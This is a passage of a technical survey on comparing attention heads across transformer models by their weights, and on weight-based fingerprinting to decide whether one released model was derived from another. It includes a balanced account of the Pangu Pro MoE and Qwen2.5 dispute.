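| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
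| Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes (residual side) | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The projection kernel has the highest average in all three models, at about 1.6 to 2.3 times the random level. In GPT-2 small the composition score is barely better than random.

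This test counts any link to a labelled head as a success, even if it connects the wrong heads, so the individual links are more informative. The projection kernel's 20 strongest links of each type included several that intervention had already established. These ran from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, and from an S-inhibition head to the queries of a name mover and two of its backups. But other known links, from heads that detect repetition to S-inhibition heads, were missing even from the top 30.

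Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the kernel to find a head nobody had labelled. Head 7 in layer 4 had unusually strong links to many other heads, but the team needed text to find out what it did. They examined its attention and found that it often attends to the current token, so they call it an identity head. Its average attention to the current token was only 0.36, compared with 0.97 for the clearest such head, so the name describes only part of its behaviour.

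After the normalization gains were folded in and the weights centred, 57 of the projection kernel's 60 strongest links stayed in its top 60, but only 16 of the composition score's did. The benchmark used the stored weights, although the composition score is meant for folded ones. Folding did not help the score find labelled heads, however, as the number of its top 60 links that involved one fell from 20 to 9.

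### Do heads with the same job have similar weights?

To test whether weight measures find heads with the same job, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared matrices of the same type across all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. They counted a pair as correct if both heads belonged to the class being tested, then averaged the areas over the seven classes and four matrix types.

The projection kernel had the best average, but it was only 0.047. This is still about 30 times the random level, which is low because few pairs share a job. For example, there are only 15 pairs of induction heads. Scores also differed widely between classes.

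| Comparison in GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | Composition score | Linear CKA | Procrustes (residual side) | Random ranking (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, by keys | 0.685 | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Previous-token heads, by keys | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Name movers, by outputs | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.430 | 0.461 | 0.0003 |
| Average over all classes and matrix types | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.0014 |

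The projection kernel did very well on the keys of induction heads, which makes sense because these heads all have to read which token came before. The same heads scored only 0.009 when compared by their value matrices. In BLOOM, the keys of induction heads scored 0.140, well above random but much lower than in GPT-2.

Previous-token heads were hard to find from their keys, even though they all attend to the same relative position, possibly because GPT-2 represents position in only a few directions. If these heads scale those directions strongly, the composition score would detect them more easily than the projection kernel would, which would explain why the composition score did better here.

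Another problem is that the kernel compares only the subspaces a head uses, which can leave out a lot about what the head does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe one such head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one foreign city, followed by the country's name. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. The vectors of countries and their own cities tend to point the same way in the residual stream, but the head's query and key matrices reverse this relationship. Without the reversal, the head could read exactly the same subspaces but attend to the country's own cities instead.

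### An artefact in the Qwen2 scores

In Qwen2, the average for same-job pairs was 0.032 for the projection kernel and 0.024 for both CKA and Procrustes. Grouped-query attention accounts for most of this result. Each layer has 14 query heads but only two key matrices and two value matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head its own copy of the shared matrices, so 1,008 pairs of heads have identical key matrices and tie for first place.

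These pairs include 10 of the 36 pairs of induction heads. The first real point on the curve therefore has a recall of 28% and a precision of 1%. Drawing a straight line to it from the usual starting point, with a recall of 0 and a precision of 100%, gives an area of

0.28 × (1 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 0.14

The reported areas are 0.145 for the projection kernel, 0.141 for CKA and 0.142 for Procrustes. The same calculation reproduces the scores of the other classes almost exactly. The key and value scores for Qwen2 therefore reflect which heads share stored weights and give almost no evidence about their jobs. On the query scores, which this problem does not affect, the projection kernel still does better than the composition score, at 0.027 against 0.007.

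### Why a basis-dependent measure can score well

CKA and the residual-side Procrustes similarity depend on a head's internal coordinates but not on which residual directions it reads or writes. Yet they did best on output-to-value pairs and on the outputs of name movers in GPT-2 small. Their scores must reflect some property that correlates with the labels, but that property need not be a shared mechanism.

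One candidate is how evenly a head scales its directions. If two heads' internal coordinates are unrelated, CKA depends mainly on how close to equal each matrix's singular values are, as it does for models with unrelated residual bases. CKA is then highest for pairs of heads whose matrices each have nearly equal singular values, regardless of what the heads do.

The strongest links fit this explanation. CKA's top 60 links involve only 24 heads, mostly in late layers and densely connected to one another, while the projection kernel's top 60 involve 52 heads. Of the 24 heads in the last two layers, 10 (42%) have labels. A ranking that favoured these layers would therefore begin with a precision of about 0.42, close to the scores of 0.41 and 0.43 that CKA and Procrustes reached on output-to-value pairs.

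Anyone could test this by giving every head a random internal basis, without changing the model's function, and rerunning the benchmark. The projection kernel's scores would stay the same. If the CKA and Procrustes scores changed substantially, the success of those two measures would depend on how GPT-2 happens to store its weights. Their poor averages in BLOOM and Qwen2 already suggest that this success does not generalize.

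Invariance alone is not enough either, since the projection kernel missed the name movers. Yamagiwa and colleagues also caution that all three models have fewer than a billion parameters, that the labels come from one task, and that other measures may capture relationships this task does not involve. They suggest repeating the comparison on other tasks with known circuits.

### Finding induction heads from positional capacity

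Bento looked for induction heads in a different way, by giving each head a single number instead of comparing pairs. The number, ρ, measures how much RoPE can change a head's QK product:

ρ = average over n of ‖W_Q^T (Θ_n − I) W_K‖_F² / ‖W_Q^T W_K‖_F²

where the distances n are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. Rewriting a head in any way that RoPE allows leaves ρ the same.

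If a head uses only one coordinate pair, and the pair's two rows in W_Q are perpendicular and equally long, then ρ is the average of 2 − 2cos(nφ), where φ is the angle by which RoPE turns the pair per token. With d_h = 128 and a context of 2,048 tokens, ρ is about 2 for the fastest pair and less than 0.01 for the slowest. A low ρ therefore means most of the head's QK product lies in slow pairs, where distance makes little difference.

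Induction heads should have a low ρ, because they look for matching content wherever it occurs. Bento measured how strongly each head behaved like an induction head on repeated random sequences and compared this with ρ.

| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
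| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

These correlations are strong for a measure computed without any text. But they pool heads from all layers, so part of each correlation could reflect depth if induction heads and low values of ρ are both common in the same layers. Comparing heads within each layer would remove the effect of depth.

A low ρ shows only that distance has little effect on a head's scores, which is not enough to identify an induction head. An induction head also has to match the current token with tokens that followed earlier copies of it, which requires information from a previous-token head, and its OV product has to copy what it finds. A head that matches countries with cities could have an equally low ρ. In Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the 30% with the lowest ρ include the ten strongest induction heads and about 300 others.

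The strongest induction heads in these four models all had a fairly low ρ, but this doesn't establish Bento's claim that a low ρ is necessary for induction. As Bento notes, ρ measures what a head can do with position, and a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given input. The definition therefore doesn't rule out an induction head with a high ρ.

Softmax can also distort ρ. Suppose W_K reads a direction in which all tokens have nearly the same value and puts the result into the slowest coordinate pairs. This adds almost the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it, but it still enlarges the denominator of ρ. If the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 1, such a component with a squared norm of 3, independent of the rest, lowers ρ from 2 to 2/4 = 0.5, so the head looks much less positional even though its attention barely changes.

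Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to change when extending a model's context with YaRN, a method that normally changes the rotations in every head. Applying YaRN to all of Mistral-7B's heads raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Changing half as many heads would probably do less damage anyway, so this result needs a comparison with a random half before it counts as support for ρ.

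### One head with several jobs

All these tests treat a head as a unit with one job. Luger and colleagues found a clear exception. Earlier work had identified a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the width of the current line. When they examined the head on a broad range of texts, they found three unrelated behaviours:

- From a newline, it attends to a previous newline, which is the behaviour already known.
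- In a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second part to the first.
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, and together these behaviours covered most of the examples the team inspected. But the descriptions were incomplete, because testing years one by one showed that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit the earlier analysis had not revealed. A stricter test, which the team has not yet done, would be to find three separate heads, one per behaviour, that together reproduce the original.

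Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, also acted on sentiment labels and dialogues. The team found no clusters for this head. It seemed to attend to whatever content the model had marked as relevant and then copy it, and the team's best guess is that all these behaviours are one general job.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret when a head has several jobs. Suppose a head's QK product is the sum of three equally large parts, one per job, and the parts are orthogonal (their inner products are zero). A second head that does only one of these jobs, in exactly the same way, has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with the first. If the second head also has two other jobs, the similarity falls to 0.33. A search for nearly identical heads would miss both cases, although the model uses the same mechanism twice in each.

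The benchmark's labels describe what heads do on one kind of sentence and on random tokens. Luger and colleagues conclude that such narrow tests rarely match a head's behaviour on ordinary text, so a pair that counts as an error may share a job that nobody has labelled.

### One computation across several heads

The opposite problem arises if several heads carry out one computation together. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) examines this in transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden processes. Theory determines exactly how the model should update its prediction for each process. The models represent the processes in perpendicular parts of the residual stream, which might suggest that each process has its own heads.

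Sometimes each head updated one process. In other cases, several heads combined to update one process, or one head contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The correct update determines only the heads' total contribution, which can be divided among them in different ways.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose one head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and writes with strength 1 in some direction. Another gives them 0.2 and 0.8 and writes with strength 0.5 in the same direction. Together they give the tokens

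0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A single head with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and strength 1.5 would contribute the same amounts. The uniqueness theorem for plain attention implies that the two arrangements differ on some inputs, but a model may never receive those inputs. The study proposes measuring this combined quantity, which it calls *effective subspace attention*, because it can reveal the computation even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

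Nobody knows how common this is in language models. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across heads in this way, but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Several heads often take part in one task, as in the completion of "Mary", but there each head has its own recognizable role. If shared computations are common, low similarity between two heads or groups of heads will be weaker evidence that their functions differ.

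### Does a model reuse weights from layer to layer?

Lamaakal (2026), in *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, argues that neighbouring layers contain redundant weights, and that differences in the order of their heads and feed-forward units hide this. The paper's method compresses a model by treating its layers like the frames of a video. It reorders the heads and units of each layer to match those of the layer before, predicts each layer from the previous one, and stores only the prediction errors. Every fourth layer is a keyframe, stored without prediction.

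The compression works well. Compressed to about 4.2 bits per parameter, the language model Pythia-1.4B had a perplexity of 15.95 on WikiText, compared with 16.25 and 16.40 with two standard 4-bit methods. At 2.8 bits it reached 16.40, while a similar method without reordering or prediction reached 17.30 at 2.9 bits.

These results are weak evidence that heads recur from layer to layer. In Lamaakal's breakdown of one compressed file, the keyframes take up 25.8% of the bits and the prediction errors of the other layers take up 64.6%. There are three predicted layers for every keyframe, so each predicted layer needs about 83% as many bits as a keyframe. If each layer largely repeated the one before, the prediction errors would be much smaller. Keyframes also use a wider range of stored values, which may account for part of the difference. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights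 in each transformer block, so the savings may have little to do with attention.

The matching could also miss heads that recur, because it reorders heads but does not change the basis inside them. Its similarity score is 70% raw cosine similarity and 30% similarity of average activations, and both depend on a head's internal coordinates.

To test for reuse, one would compare the QK and OV products of heads in different layers and then replace one head with its match. Cao and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far, on head sharing, but they chose matches from the stored query and key matrices. Nobody has yet shown whether matching heads by both products would work better.

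## Observation of released models: weight similarity as evidence of common origin

Developers often build on a released model instead of training one from scratch. Licences may allow this only on certain conditions, such as crediting the original, and disputes arise when someone suspects that a developer has ignored them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which the team behind Llama3-V had derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged this and withdrew Llama3-V.

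If the developer denies a connection between two models, the weights may be the best public evidence. A test of origin should give the same result for every equivalent version of a model. Otherwise it could miss a real descendant whose heads are in a different order or whose weights are expressed in a different basis. These changes can happen without any intent to hide the connection, since some compression methods change the basis and AdamW can move weights along an orbit.

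The opposite error, a high score for models that share no weights, can lead to a false accusation. Xu and colleagues therefore list reliability among the requirements for a *fingerprint* (a signature that identifies a model), meaning that unrelated models should not have similar fingerprints.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. The group concluded that Huawei had derived its open model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward components, called experts. Developers can make such a model by *upcycling*, which means starting from the weights of an ordinary model and training further. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had done this while reporting that it had trained the model itself.

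As evidence, the group calculated the standard deviation of all the entries in each layer's W_Q, and did the same for W_K, W_V and W_O. This gave each model four profiles, each with one number per layer. They then correlated the two models' profiles, stretching the shorter one by interpolation when the models had different depths.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Among models with a documented origin, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned by Nvidia had nearly the same profiles as the original, and a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model remained similar to its source.

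Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the conclusion the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The company acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said was properly licensed and marked.

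The original repository disappeared from GitHub. A copy that the user sweetsky123 posted as *LLM-Fingerprint* includes further comparisons, in which the two models had similar profiles for their query, key and value biases and normalization weights. It mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and supported the accusation, but HonestAGI acknowledged that it could not verify them.

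### What the standard deviation measures

If a matrix W has N entries with mean m, its standard deviation σ satisfies

σ² = ‖W‖_F² / N − m²

The mean is normally close to zero, so σ is almost exactly the Frobenius norm divided by √N. Rotations don't change this norm, so rotating the residual stream or the coordinates inside heads has almost no effect on the profiles. Reordering the heads doesn't affect them either.

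HonestAGI also described the method as robust to "linear projection". It is not robust to the general changes of basis that leave a head's function unchanged, because multiplying W_Q by a factor and dividing W_K by the same factor changes both norms. A factor that is the same in every layer does not affect the correlation, but the factor can differ between layers. For example, a three-layer model with the query profile (1, 2, 3) and the key profile (3, 2, 1) can have an equivalent model with the query profile (3, 2, 1) and the key profile (1, 2, 3). The correlation between the two models is then −1 for both the query and key profiles.

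A low correlation therefore cannot rule out a common origin. But arbitrary rescaling doesn't explain the high correlation between Pangu and Qwen, because it would be more likely to hide a similarity than to create one. The more important question is whether separately trained models can have similar profiles.

### Could similar training produce similar profiles?

Two profiles can correlate strongly just because both rise with depth. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98, although one grows linearly and the other quadratically. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a profile with dozens of layers contains far fewer independent observations than layers. An ordinary significance test for correlation assumes independent observations, so it would understate how easily such a match could arise by chance.

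Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the standard-deviation method and three others on pairs of released models: 27 pairs from separate developers or training pipelines, 10 pairs of different-sized models from the same series, and 20 pairs in which one model is a further-trained version of the other. The table shows the range of scores.

| Method | Separate origin | Same series, different size | Original and further-trained version |
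|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation profiles | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Trace (Frobenius-norm profiles) | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | not applicable | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| AWM | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.67 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Five of the 27 pairs with separate origins scored above Pangu's 0.927 on the standard-deviation method. The highest-scoring pair was Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, at 0.956, followed by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, at 0.952.

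Chen and colleagues rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1 in their charts, but apparently not in their table, which includes negative HuRef scores. If they did rescale the correlations in the table, 0.956 would correspond to an original correlation of 0.912, and these numbers would not be directly comparable with HonestAGI's.

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B scored 0.93 on the standard-deviation method but only 0.23 on Trace, the method that Chen and colleagues propose. This gap is puzzling because Trace uses the Frobenius norm of each matrix, so the two methods should nearly match for attention matrices. Trace also covers three feed-forward matrices per layer. If the 0.93 is a plain average over the four attention matrices, the feed-forward profiles would need an average correlation of about −0.7 to explain the gap. That is possible, but a difference in how the team implemented the two methods could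 also explain it.

The clearest evidence about training recipes comes from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Their standard-deviation score was 0.984, or 0.968 if the table is rescaled, and both values are higher than the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen. AWM, which looks for matching weights, gave the two Llama models only 0.012. A shared recipe can therefore produce a correlation this high without any sign of shared weights. It doesn't always do so, since two sizes of Gemma scored only 0.57.

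Other results seem to favour the standard-deviation method. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting derived models. The two findings are compatible. Most fine-tuned models have almost the same profiles as their originals, so a threshold just below 1 separates them from everything else. Pangu's score of 0.927 would fall below that threshold. But long continued training can also lower the score of a real descendant, and Huawei reports in its documentation that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. We would need scores from many heavily retrained models to know whether 0.927 is typical of them.

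The similar feed-forward, bias and normalization profiles are weaker evidence of common origin than the same number of independent matches would be, because all of them could follow from the same training recipe. A developer can copy the use of query, key and value biases without copying weights. The similar shapes of the bias profiles are harder to dismiss, but few recent open models have such biases, so it is difficult to find out how often unrelated models would match.

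Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models, listing it as a model "of unclear origin". They plotted the results for all pairs but stated no conclusion about Pangu in the text. HonestAGI's correlations are a reason to investigate further, but they don't establish whether Huawei used Qwen's weights or trained Pangu from scratch, since there is evidence that unrelated models can score as high.

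### Fingerprints built from invariants

Before the dispute, researchers had worked on fingerprints that don't depend on the basis. HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, started from the observation that the direction of a model's full weight vector barely changes after pretraining. Cosine similarity between two models' raw weights is therefore enough to detect a common origin if nobody has reordered the weights or rewritten them in another basis. To handle weights that have been changed in these ways, HuRef multiplies the embeddings of selected tokens by products of the model's matrices, including the QK and OV products. The results are expressed in terms of tokens, so they don't depend on the basis inside heads or the basis of the residual stream.

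In tests by Chen and colleagues, HuRef separated the groups clearly. All but one of the 27 pairs with separate origins scored below 0.09. The exception was Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, which scored 0.38 and also had the highest standard-deviation score. Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that HuRef's result depends on the chosen tokens. An accuser who selects the tokens can raise the score of two unrelated models, so a fair test would have to fix them in advance.

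The paper's own method, SELF, avoids this problem by using only weights. Its fingerprint consists of the singular values and eigenvalues of query-key products from the first several layers. No change of basis inside a head can alter these values. The tested models include Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which use RoPE, so many of the changes in the paper's analysis would alter what these models compute. SELF is therefore invariant to more changes than necessary, so it is robust but discards information that could distinguish models.

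Zhang and colleagues chose QK products because they expect fine-tuning to change what heads write more than where they attend. Chen and colleagues found a possible exception when they compared a mathematical Qwen model with versions trained further by several methods. The main directions of the key and value matrices barely moved, while those of the query matrix varied most between methods. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, noticeably changed the query directions. But changes in direction need not affect singular values much.

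GhostSpec also uses singular values but covers both the QK and OV products. It calculates a distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then finds the best way to match the layers in order, with a penalty for skipping any. This lets it compare models when a developer has removed or added layers.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to the gate matrix, which many models have in each feed-forward layer to control how strongly each unit contributes. They measure how evenly the matrix's singular values are distributed, average the results within eight groups of layers, and calculate the squared correlation between two models' eight averages. In their main test, nine related pairs scored at least 0.973 and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.229.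 Six pairs involving pruning (removing weights or layers), lower-precision storage or distillation scored at least 0.911.

This is a wide gap, but all 14 unrelated pairs came from different model families. With only eight numbers per model, two models with the same trend over depth could score high, just as they can with standard deviations. Comparing separately trained models that share a recipe would test this more directly.

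### How low is the false-positive rate?

Several of these methods make no errors in their authors' tests, but the tests are small. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) tests 60 pairs of related models and 90 pairs of unrelated ones. Its method matches the two models' weights, then compares them with a debiased form of CKA, and it classified every pair correctly. A method that makes no errors on 90 independent pairs of unrelated models could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

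The 27 pairs with separate origins in the study by Chen and colleagues are not independent, because they involve only eight models and each model appears in several pairs. A new model with an unusual recipe could behave differently from all eight.

The measured error rate also depends on which unrelated pairs are tested. Models in a real dispute usually resemble each other in some way, since that is what prompts the accusation, so an error rate measured on models from different families may be too low. AWM seems to do well on the harder test of pairs from the same series, most of which scored below 0.1. The one high score, 0.67, was for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, and may mean that these two do share weights.

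Comparing activations produces more false positives. REEF, a method published in 2025, uses CKA to compare two models' activations on the same texts and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. Tang and colleagues tested it on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, averaging 0.72. Correcting the bias of CKA lowered the average for unrelated pairs to 0.65 and the average for related pairs from 0.84 to 0.80, but the two groups' scores still overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B scored as more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

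### Reconstructing the transformation

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, looks for a specific correspondence between the coordinates of two models. It begins with the token embeddings:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and let the columns of E and E' be their embeddings in the two models.
2. Find the rotation or reflection R that brings E closest to E', using the singular value decomposition of E'E^T.
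3. Find the reordering P of the d coordinates that is closest to R, meaning the one with the largest t = tr(PR^T). If R is itself a reordering, t equals d.
4. Calculate how likely such a large t would be if the models were unrelated.

For unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein assume that R is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection. The probability that a fixed P gives a value of at least t is then roughly e^{−t²/2} or less. Because the method chooses the best of d! possible reorderings, the probability has to be multiplied by d!, which gives

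p ≤ d! · e^{−t²/2}

In a model with d = 896, t must exceed about 102 to be significant. This is only 11% of the maximum, so even a weak correspondence across many coordinates is enough.

The method classified every case on LeaFBench correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and 10^−125,105 would have given the same result. Among the 25 additional models, it found all the known relationships, including those involving models made by upcycling and pruning. It found no significant relationship between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which come from different companies.

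MDIR can also match individual layers. It correctly found that the 48 layers of SOLAR-10.7B came from the first 24 and the last 24 layers of Mistral 7B. Two unrelated models would be very unlikely to produce such a detailed match, and outsiders can check it against the developer's account.

The tiny probabilities should not be taken literally. They rely on Zhang and Goldstein's proof that R is uniformly random if one model's embeddings are random numbers, as they are before training. Trained embeddings are not random, and Adam treats each coordinate separately, which could make the same coordinates stand out in every model. But unrelated models would pass the threshold only if a large share of their coordinates corresponded, so moderate departures from randomness are unlikely to matter.

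### Shared starting weights and heavy retraining

To check that MDIR detects shared weights and not shared data, Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million parameters each, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly even when trained on different data, while those with different seeds showed no significant match, even with the same data.

This supports the method but also limits what a positive result means. Two models that start from the same random numbers count as related even if neither developer used the other's trained model. Before treating a match as evidence of copying, an investigator would have to consider whether both developers could have used the same code, model dimensions and seed. MDIR also cannot establish which of two related models came first, or whether both came from a third.

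Zhang and Goldstein then tested what happens when a developer changes the tokenizer. They replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with new ones initialized to zero and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens using a different vocabulary.

| Training tokens (billions) | t (maximum 896) | Coordinates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | 896 |
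| 12.05 | 325.9 | 896 |

The first result was not significant, but all later ones were. The signal returned because the other layers still read the residual stream in its original coordinates, so training had to fit the new embeddings to those coordinates.

The experiment resembles what HonestAGI alleged about Pangu, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but Huawei reports about a thousand times as much training for Pangu as the experiment used. Zhang and Goldstein state that MDIR still gives very strong results for models trained on trillions of additional tokens. Tang and colleagues, however, warn more generally that extensive continued training or structural pruning can weaken weight-based fingerprints.

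Another reason a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one is that MDIR cannot recover every transformation that preserves a model's function, as Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge. Failing to find a correspondence therefore doesn't prove that two models are independent.

### Common origin and common mechanism

Even a conclusive test of origin doesn't establish that two models still compute the same things. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B, with the same typical size as the embeddings' own entries. The model's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but its origin was still obvious, with t at 1,022 out of a possible 1,024.

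Ordinary training can also change particular weight matrices substantially while barely affecting the results of origin tests. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with its "Thinking" version, and all four methods in their table gave scores of at least 0.998. They then used a stricter measure, which compares the main directions of each weight matrix and averages the scores of the three that agree least, in the three least similar layers. It gave 0.184. This measure is designed to pick out the largest changes, so the low score doesn't mean that the models have little in common.

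Models can also share a mechanism without sharing an origin. Induction heads, for example, appear in many separately trained models. In the experiment with four small models, the embeddings of models with different seeds did not match significantly, but Zhang and Goldstein still saw block-like patterns when they compared the attention matrices. They suggest that training on the same data may produce similar attention features without similar weights.

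Tests of origin also combine evidence from the whole model, or from parts without heads, such as the embeddings, whereas a claim that two heads share a mechanism needs evidence about those heads. If MDIR finds a correspondence, it can help researchers get that evidence, because R and the layer matching bring the two models into common coordinates. Researchers can then compare the heads' QK and OV products directly and test on real text whether the heads behave alike.
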